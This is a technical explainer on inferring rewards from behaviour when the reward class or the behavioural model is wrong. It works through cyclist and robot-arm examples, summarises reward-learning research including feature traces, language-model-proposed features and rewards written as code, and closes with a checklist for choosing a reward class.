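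A reward class with the right two features does much better. The true weights are 1 for staying in the yard and −1 for driving. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers 0.90 and −1.05, a STARC distance of only 0.02 from the true reward. An observer who doesn't know that the gate sticks infers 0.98 and −1.23, attributing part of the gate's effect to a penalty for driving. Neither result is exact, but neither inferred reward can contain a large potential, because the class cannot express one.

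The restriction has to apply to the rewards the algorithm may return as well as to the agent's true reward. Knowing that the true reward is simple doesn't help if the algorithm may return a complicated one, because under a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, the full class contains misleading counterparts of every true reward. Skalse and Abate also describe a probabilistic version. If the true reward lies in some set, such as the sparse rewards, with probability 0.95, and the algorithm returns a member of that set whenever one fits, then robustness on the set gives a correct ranking with probability at least 0.95.

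### A wrong temperature needs room to rescale

Suppose the cyclist who faces real glass, with rewards of 0, 1 and −1, has β = 0.25, but the observer assumes β = 1. The cyclist then chooses the three routes with probabilities of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.25. An observer with free weights on speed and glass infers weights of 0.25 and −0.75 instead of 1 and −3, but still ranks the routes correctly.

A bound on the weights can prevent this rescaling, and so can a choice of units. Suppose the observer fixes the weight on speed at 1 to express everything in units of speed, which leaves the true weights in the class. The remaining weight has to reproduce the share of rides over glass, which gives a penalty of 1.76 and rewards of 0, 1 and 0.24. The fast route now ranks above the slow one, although the cyclist prefers the slow one. If the cyclist were more consistent than assumed, with β = 4, the inferred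 penalty would be 8.7. Fixing one weight is harmless if the observer knows β, but otherwise it turns an error about consistency into an error about preferences.

### Small changes in behaviour

A behavioural model might also be nearly right, always predicting a policy close to the agent's. Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if their policies are never more than δ apart. They prove that a model is ε-robust to all δ-perturbations exactly when it maps any two rewards more than ε apart to policies more than δ apart (Theorem 71). This assumes that the model can still produce the agent's policy.

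With an unrestricted class, no continuous model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, because two rewards near zero can rank all policies in opposite orders yet produce almost the same behaviour. For example, a cyclist with a weight of 0.01 on speed takes the fast route with probability 0.337, and one with a weight of −0.01 does so with probability 0.330.

Theorem 84 shows that normalising the rewards to the same length doesn't solve the problem. If the class contains every reward of some fixed length, a continuous model still fails for every ε below 1. The proof adds a large reward that has no effect on the ranking, such as a potential-shaping term, to a tiny reward that does. In the example with three routes, the large reward can be a constant. The rewards 0.99, 1 and 1.01 have the same length as 1.01, 1 and 0.99, and they lead to almost identical behaviour because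 nearly all of their length comes from the constant, but they give the routes opposite rankings.

The proof depends on rewards that are almost trivial, meaning that they make all policies nearly equally good. A reward class that excludes them avoids the problem, by an argument that is not in Skalse and Abate's paper. Suppose the class is closed and bounded and contains no trivial reward. Suppose also that the model is continuous and that the policy it predicts for a reward determines how that reward ranks policies, as in the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models. STARC distance varies continuously away from trivial rewards, so the set of reward pairs in the class that are at least ε apart is also closed and bounded. The model predicts different policies for the two rewards in each of these pairs, and the difference between the policies varies continuously, so its minimum over the set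 is positive. For any δ below that minimum, the condition in Theorem 71 holds on the class.

In practice, this means standardising rewards as the STARC distance does, instead of dividing each one by its own length. The gain depends on how far the rewards in the class stay from zero. If the class allows weights on speed with absolute values between 0.5 and 2, two cyclists with opposite tastes have policies at least 0.45 apart in Euclidean distance. With weights of 0.01 and −0.01, their policies are 0.009 apart.

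The disadvantage of a reward class with a fixed scale is that it can't compensate for a wrong temperature. Allowing a range of scales keeps some of both kinds of tolerance. The class also excludes the rewards of nearly indifferent agents, so if the agent is one of them, the class doesn't contain the true reward.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2023) construct small, adversarially chosen biases that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also identify assumptions under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error. The speed-only class has such a bound near a weight of 1, where a bias that lowers the mean speed by 0.1 lowers the weight by about 0.22. But if a weight is close to zero, a small error in it can reverse the ranking.

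Experimental results are more encouraging than the worst cases. Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan, Critch and Dragan that tried many models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Options and information that the observer gets wrong

An observer can also be wrong about which options the agent had, as with the robot behind a locked gate. Suppose a cyclist who values only speed has never heard of the fastest of three routes, and takes the middle one with probability 0.73 and the slowest otherwise. An observer who thinks the cyclist knew all three routes will conclude that the cyclist is avoiding the fastest. Fitting a reward that depends only on speed then gives speed a weight of −0.41, when the true weight is 1. If the reward class is a table with a separate value for each route, the estimated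 reward for the fastest route is minus infinity.

The opposite mistake can be harmless. If the observer doesn't know about the slow route and discards the mornings on which the cyclist took it, the remaining choices between middle and fast still imply a weight of 1, because in the Boltzmann model the relative odds of two options don't depend on a third. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) classify such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and find that some kinds neither help nor harm on average, while others lead a robot to infer the opposite of what it should.

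Steinhardt and Evans discuss further cases in a 2017 blog post, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, including biases, private information and long-term plans. A student may dislike studying but do it every night to do well in a test. An observer whose recordings end before the test may conclude that the student enjoys studying. A reward class with no feature for the test result leads to the same conclusion, so the error in the inferred reward isn't enough to tell whether the reward class or the model of planning caused it.

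### Inferring the reward and the bias together

Assuming a behavioural model can be risky, but *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that an observer can't instead learn the model from the same data as the reward without further assumptions. Many combinations of a reward and a behavioural model produce the same policy, such as the cyclist's policy of taking the routes with probabilities of 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090.

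| Rewards of slow, middle, fast | Behavioural model | Best route |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, −1 | Boltzmann-rational with correct beliefs | Middle |
| 0, 1, 2 | Boltzmann-rational, believes that the fast route costs 3 | Fast |
| 0, −1, 1 | Prefers worse routes (β = −1) | Fast |
| 0, 0, 0 | Follows a habit with these probabilities | Any |

Choosing the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model doesn't solve the problem. As Skalse and Abate summarise the result, a learner that favours joint simplicity always faces degenerate solutions that fail to capture what the agent wants. The last row of the table shows why, since its reward could hardly be simpler and its model just describes the policy.

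Restricting the reward class to speed excludes the first and third rows but doesn't identify the reward, because it still allows both a weight of 1 with a false belief and a weight of 0 with a habit. If the observer allows any false belief, every weight on speed fits, including negative ones. The observer therefore has to restrict the behavioural models too, or use other evidence, such as what the cyclist does after learning that the road is clear. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) learnt the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps and, according to Skalse and Abate, concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges.

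### Guarantees with imperfect experts

Two papers from 2026 address how much an observer can learn from experts who fall short of the assumed standard. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends its guarantees, in an appendix, to experts who don't follow the assumed model, for example because the assumed temperature is wrong. All the bounds on transfer then gain an error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This term depends on how the expert behaves, so more demonstrations from the same expert don't remove it.

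The formula for single choices shows why such a bound is plausible. If we set β = 1 and measure suboptimality in reward plus entropy, as the paper does for learnt policies, the suboptimality equals KL(p ‖ p⋆), the departure from the model. The error in the reward can't exceed this divergence, which is 0.73 for the cyclist with the false belief and 0.04 for the one who avoids the middle route. The bound can be loose, since a speed-only class has no error in the second case. The bound requires the true reward to be in the class.

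*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probabilistic behavioural model with a declared bound on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The method keeps every reward under which all demonstrators stay within their bounds. The shortfall is the earlier (non)compatibility measure, with returns multiplied by 1 − γ. To fix the scale, the method requires rewards on states and actions to be non-negative and sum to one.

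On this scale, the speed-loving cyclist's rewards are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. The cyclist with the false belief earns 0.28 on average, 0.385 below the best. With a declared bound of 0.39, the method accepts the true reward, but it also accepts a reward of 1 for the middle route and 0 for the others, under which the shortfall is 0.335. Adding a second cyclist, with the same tastes and correct beliefs, rules out this middle-only reward. The second cyclist's declared bound is 0.15, and their shortfall is 0.142 under the true reward but 0.755 under the middle-only reward.

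The number of records from each cyclist affects a pooled likelihood but not the intersection, if there are enough records to estimate both policies. If fewer than about 21% of the records come from the informed cyclist, the speed-only fit gives a negative weight. Kim and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for two existing approaches, a maximum-entropy estimator with a separate temperature for each demonstrator and an estimator based on ranking the demonstrators. For each, they construct datasets on which its error stays above a fixed constant while the guaranteed error of the intersection method becomes as small as desired.

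Their guarantees limit how far the truly optimal policy can fall short under any acceptable reward. One result bounds this shortfall by the distance between the optimal policy's occupancy measure and some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures, plus the average of their declared suboptimality bounds, weighted by the same mixture. This bound is useful only if some mixture is nearly optimal. Another result needs no such mixture, but it requires that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator rules it out. That demonstrator is already close to its suboptimality bound under some correct reward, and changing to the wrong reward increases the optimal policy's advantage over the demonstrator enough to exceed the bound.

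A new demonstrator is certain to shrink the set if it spends a large enough share of its time on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. That share, divided by the number of pairs already visited, must exceed the declared bound. For example, if 10 pairs have been visited and the new demonstrator spends 20% of its time on other pairs, the bound must be below 0.02.

The declared bounds replace the behavioural model, and they can be wrong too. If the observer declares a bound of 0.3 for the cyclist with the false belief, the method excludes the true reward. Bounds that are too generous leave many acceptable rewards, and a constant reward is always acceptable because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore add further criteria for choosing among the acceptable rewards. If someone combines the method with a restricted class that contains a constant reward,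 at least one acceptable reward always remains, so the observer can't rely on an empty set to detect that the true reward is missing.

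## Detecting and repairing a reward class that is too small

An observer can't always rely on an empty set of acceptable rewards to show that the class is too small, but can still compare the best-fitting reward's predictions with the agent's behaviour. How much this comparison reveals depends on how many kinds of behaviour the class could have fitted.

### Predictions that the data can contradict

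If the reward depends only on speed, the cyclist's odds of choosing the middle route over the slow one equal the odds of choosing the fast route over the middle one, because the speed difference is the same in both pairs. The cyclist who avoids broken glass has odds of 2.7 for middle over slow and 0.14 for fast over middle, so no weight on speed fits these choices.

With a limited number of records, the observer also has to rule out chance. A likelihood-ratio test compares how probable the records are under the best speed-only reward and under the best reward table. At the usual 5% level, the test has roughly an even chance of detecting the misfit after eight mornings. If the penalty for glass is 0.2 instead of 3, the test needs about 2,500 mornings to have the same chance, but the speed-only reward still ranks the routes correctly. With enough records, the test rejects almost any restricted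 class, so the observer should also check how large the misfit is and whether a richer class changes the ranking.

Another test is to fit the same class to different parts of the data. If the class contains the true reward and the behavioural model is right, the fitted weights should agree up to sampling error. The cyclist's choices imply a weight on speed of 1 when the fast route is closed and −2 when the slow route is closed. With 100 mornings in each condition, these estimates are nearly eight standard errors apart.

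A table with one number for each route passes both tests, because it can match any choice frequencies and the odds between the other two routes stay the same when one closes. Holding back some of the records for testing doesn't help if they come from the same glassy mornings. Like the neural network without an input for glass, the table fails only when the council sweeps the roads, because it still predicts that the cyclist will avoid the fast route. On average, three swept mornings then provide enough evidence to favour the true reward over the table by a factor of 20. A held-out environment is therefore useful only if it changes something that the class leaves out. An observer who doesn't know what that is can only try environments that differ in many ways.

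### Inferring a confidence along with the reward

A household robot may get too few demonstrations from its owner for these tests. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a method for this situation. The method uses a reward that is linear in features and treats the β of the Boltzmann model as an unknown that measures how well the reward class explains the person's behavior.

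1. The method considers only weight vectors θ of length 1, and pairs each with a range of values for β.
2. For each pair, it calculates the probability of the demonstrated path ξ, where φ(ξ) is the path's feature totals and the sum runs over a sample of alternative paths:

   P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(β θ · φ(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ exp(β θ · φ(ξ′))

3. It multiplies these probabilities by the prior and rescales them, which gives a joint posterior over θ and β.
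4. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, it raises a flag.

Bobu and colleagues call β the situational confidence. We must restrict the weight vector's length because doubling the weights and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. For the same reason, the fitted confidence equals the length the weight vector would have if it were unrestricted and β were fixed at 1, so we can get the cyclist's fitted confidence from that length. The table assumes unlimited data and measures misfit by KL divergence, as before. In the fourth row, the middle route has a hill so steep that the cyclist never takes it. In the last row, the cyclist likes speed but chooses carelessly, with a true β of 0.25.

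| Cyclist | Features in the class | Fitted weights | Confidence | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes speed, no glass | Speed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids glass | Speed, glass | 1, −3 | 3.16 | 0 |
| Avoids glass | Speed | −0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Avoids a hill | Speed | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.23 |
| Careless, no glass | Speed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

For the cyclist who avoids glass, confidence falls from 3.16 to 0.23 when the glass feature is left out of the class, as intended. But confidence is almost the same for the careless cyclist, even though the class contains the true reward. Leaving out the hill raises confidence above what the observer would infer on flat roads. Confidence measures how strongly the choices depend on the features in the class, so a missing feature lowers it only if the behaviour looks close to random in terms of the known features. An observer with enough data should therefore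 also check the misfit.

### Pushes on a robot arm

The idea first appeared in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a study of physical corrections. A robot arm carries a cup near a person, who can push the arm when it does something wrong. Someone who wants the arm farther from their body may push it away and slightly down. If the robot's reward class has a feature for height above the table but none for distance from people, an ordinary algorithm infers that the person wants the cup lower.

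The full calculation over θ and β is too slow to run during a push, so the 2018 method estimates β from wasted effort. It works out how the push u changes the features of the planned path, then finds the smallest push u⋆ that would have changed them in the same way. The estimate is

β = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u⋆‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. If a push has a squared size of 10 and one of 9 would have been enough, β is 3.5. If one of 3 would have been enough, β is 0.5, which suggests that the person wanted something other than the change in the known features.

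To test the estimate, the researchers asked 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm carrying a cup. Participants used a single push during the task to adjust the cup's distance from the table, its distance from the person, or its angle. The researchers then varied which of these features the robot knew about, so that the same push could count as explained in one analysis and unexplained in another. Estimated confidence was close to zero for unexplained pushes and varied widely for explained ones, but was significantly higher on average for explained pushes (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Because the test compares averages, it does not show how often the method would misjudge a single push. Unexplained pushes also caused non-negligible changes in the features the robot knew about, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things that nobody meant to teach it.

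### Demonstrations with and without the right feature

In the 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide the arm by hand as it moved a coffee cup across a laptop, from a high shelf to just above a table. The robot's reward class had features for efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers used 19 weight vectors, nine values of β between 0.01 and 100, and 1,500 sampled paths for comparison.

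When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. The most probable value of β, which measures this confidence, was around 100 for the best single demonstration but around 1 for all 12 together, because two people had come too close to the laptop. A few imperfect demonstrations can therefore lower β a hundredfold, even when the reward class can express the true reward. Only the relative size of β is meaningful, so Bobu and colleagues recommend using a few simulated demonstrations to set the threshold.

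Next, participants had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a requirement the reward class could not express. The posterior was nearly uniform over the weight vectors and concentrated on the lowest values of β. Pooling all 12 demonstrations made the low confidence even clearer.

The result changed when people gave the same kind of demonstration from a different starting position. Some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop as well as the body, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, which gave low confidence. For the whole group, confidence was lower than in the original laptop task, though the laptop remained the favoured explanation. Detecting that a feature was missing therefore depended on some demonstrations avoiding the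 body without also avoiding the laptop.

In the last case, the class had the right feature but defined it unnaturally. The researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, and the feature was the sum of the cup's distances from the table along the path. The best path under this feature lowers the cup to the table at once, but most people lowered it gradually. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the correct weights, but all 12 together did, with reasonably high confidence. More demonstrations helped here because people's departures from the best path did not consistently favour another feature.

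Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't distinguish a missing feature from an error in the Boltzmann model. They also expect it to work less well with expressive reward classes, because some wrong reward in the class will usually fit a single demonstration. Ruling out every reward in such a class takes many varied demonstrations. The method is therefore most useful with a small class and little data.

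### Learning less from what the class cannot explain

Once a robot has detected an input that it can't explain, it can stop and ask, ignore the input, or give it less weight. The Bobu and colleagues study of 2018 does the last of these. After each push, the robot changes its reward weights by

α p (φ(pushed path) − φ(planned path))

where α sets the size of the step and p is the estimated probability that the class can explain the push. The earlier pushes, for which the researchers knew the answer, serve to convert confidence into this probability. An ordinary method would set p to 1 every time.

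Another 12 people tried both versions on four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot's reward class included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. The researchers showed participants the desired path in advance so that everyone would teach the same one.

They measured regret as the difference in features between the robot's path and the ideal one. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, regret was significantly lower with the cautious method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between methods (p = 0.9991), although a study of this size could have missed a modest difference. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood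 what they wanted did not differ significantly.

Discounting a person's pushes keeps the robot from changing weights that are already right, but it does not help the robot learn what the person wanted. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle will keep holding the cup at the wrong angle.

### Asking a person to teach the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) have the robot ask for feature traces when its confidence is low, rather than for more demonstrations of the whole task. A feature trace is a movement from a state where the missing feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, for example, a person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable.

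The method assumes that the feature falls steadily along each trace, apart from some human error. Every pair of states in a trace then shows which of the two should have the higher value. A trace of 39 states, the average length in one experiment, provides 741 such pairs. A neural network φ learns from them using

P(s has more of the feature than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

The training also encourages all traces to share a starting value and to share an ending value. The robot adds the learnt feature to its reward class with a weight of zero, then uses the push that triggered the request to update the weight.

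The researchers taught six features to a real robot arm and tested them on 10,000 positions, many far from the traces. With ten traces, most of the learnt features closely resembled the intended ones. The hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, was right only in its general shape. The designers still had to pay attention to the inputs. Training on positions and orientations together worked badly because of accidental correlations, so the reported results use one or the other.

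They then compared the method with deep maximum-entropy IRL on three tasks in which the robot knew two features and lacked a third. The deep reward network also received the known features, and its demonstrations contained more states than the traces. The rewards learnt from feature traces were closer to the true reward with every amount of data and led to better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. Both methods could represent a missing feature, so the advantage came from what the person was asked to show. A demonstration shows only the combined effect of all features on good paths, whereas a trace isolates one feature and includes states that a good path would avoid.

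Twelve users new to the method also taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much better than untrained networks and not significantly worse than those of experts (p = 0.0964). But the users all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. A person who pushes a robot away may not know whether noise, speed or distance is the problem, and would struggle to give a trace for something as abstract as comfort. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to a case where the person teaches every feature separately before demonstrating the task.

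Two recent methods query people about features that the class already contains. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that looks for statistical signs that the demonstrations contain too little information about a feature. The robot then describes this uncertainty in words and asks for demonstrations that address it. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, this recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same kind of detection to choose questions about people's preferences, and assumes a set of candidate features. Both methods reduce ambiguity within a class, so they can't help if the relevant feature is not among the candidates.

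### Features proposed by a language model

Language models are another source of features, since their training data includes a great deal of text about what people care about when they water plants or carry coffee. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ALGAE, a method that adds features one at a time.

1. The method fits a linear reward with the current features, using maximum-entropy IRL.
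2. It plans the best path under that reward.
3. It gives a language model this path, the person's demonstration and a description of the task, and asks which missing feature best explains the difference.
4. The language model writes code that calculates the feature from the raw state.
5. The method refits the weights and repeats the process if the new path is still too far from the demonstration.

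The experiments used GPT-4o. Some ran on 5 × 5 grids with irrelevant objects and either a hazard to avoid or a resource to visit. Others used a simulated arm carrying coffee near a laptop and a person, with 97 numbers describing each state. The researchers tested the rewards after moving either the goal or the objects, which is a stronger test than predicting more demonstrations of the same kind. They scored each plan from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. With new goals, ALGAE scored 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 on the three grid tasks and 0.90 on the task of avoiding the laptop.

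In simulation, the last step measured the distance between paths using the true features, which a real observer doesn't have. Peng and colleagues suggest that a human judge would be ideal in practice. Without one, a good fit after adding a feature is weak evidence that it is the right feature. Suppose the cyclist's fast route is covered in glass and also passes a school. A language model might reasonably propose the school as the explanation. A reward on speed and the school then fits the glassy mornings perfectly, with the same weights as a reward on speed and glass. After the council sweeps the road, that reward is wrong in the same way as the table was. Common sense also can't supply a feature that the raw state doesn't record.

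### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a language model write the whole reward function in Python. The system receives no description of the task. It starts with states from expert demonstrations and from random behaviour, and the language model writes several programs meant to give the expert states higher rewards.

An evolutionary search then improves these programs. It selects better programs more often, gives the language model examples that they score incorrectly so that it can revise them, and keeps the best of the old and new versions. For some tasks, the system also trains an agent on the best reward so far and adds the agent's behaviour to the negative examples. This exposes programs that give an agent high reward even when it doesn't behave like the expert.

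One set of experiments used 20 levels of BabyAI, a collection of grid worlds with tasks such as opening doors and picking up objects. The researchers designed three of the levels themselves so that the language model could not have been trained on public code for them. With eight expert demonstrations per task, the programs ranked every expert state above every negative state, even on held-out data. The table compares the success rates of agents trained on the learnt rewards, agents trained on the true reward, and agents trained with GAIL, an imitation method that received 2,000 demonstrations per task.

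| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Place an object between others (new) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Open the matching door (new) | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Several tasks with one reward | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

The matching-door task shows why held-out accuracy is not enough. The reward program separated expert states from the others perfectly, but an agent trained on it succeeded less than half as often as one trained on the true reward. The program may have been wrong about states in neither set, or it may have been correct but given the agent too little guidance along the way. Sapora and colleagues found the second problem on the two-door task, where an early reward left agents stuck until the language model reshaped it.

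On four simulated walking tasks, agents trained on rewards written by GPT-4o earned 77% to 97% as much as agents trained on the true reward. They averaged slightly more than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on the three simpler bodies, but less on the humanoid (5,809 points to GAIL's 6,521). Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model had trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state. Newer models may do better, but finding each reward took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

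In a third experiment, the expert data came from people using a phone's clock app, and the negative examples came from other apps. A program that only recognised the clock app could separate the two sets. To guard against this, the system uses the language model to label which expert states complete the task and treats the rest as negative examples, so the test's reliability depends on the accuracy of those labels.

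Code can express almost any reward on the inputs it receives, so a perfect fit is as little evidence for a program as it is for a table. The advantage of code is that someone can read it and notice, for example, that it checks only which app is open. The choice of inputs still restricts the reward class. GRACE's programs take only the current state, so they could not express the penalty for driving for the robot that travels between its dock and the yard, unless the state recorded the last move.

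### An order of checks

These findings, together with the earlier results on ambiguity and behavioural models, suggest an order of work for someone choosing a reward class.

1. Decide how the reward will be used. To imitate an agent in the same environment, a class that predicts its behaviour well may be enough. To plan in other environments, the remaining checks are necessary.
2. Before collecting data, list what the agent might care about and confirm that the inputs record it. If the dynamics are known, the rank condition shows whether the chosen features leave room for potential shaping. Leave the overall scale of the weights free unless the agent's β is known.
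3. Fit the small class and compare its predictions with the behaviour in each state and under each condition. Compare it with a richer class too, and ignore a misfit that is too small to affect the ranking.
4. If the misfit matters, look for explanations other than a missing feature. Compare the agent's choices in the same state after different histories, and find out what it believed and which options it had. If the agent is a person, it may be enough to ask.
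5. Add features one at a time, from the person or from a language model, and refit after each.
6. Test the surviving rewards in held-out environments, including any reward that fitted perfectly from the start. Choose environments where these rewards predict different choices, and where features that usually occur together come apart.
7. If no such environment is available, keep every reward that fits and choose a plan whose worst loss among them is acceptable.
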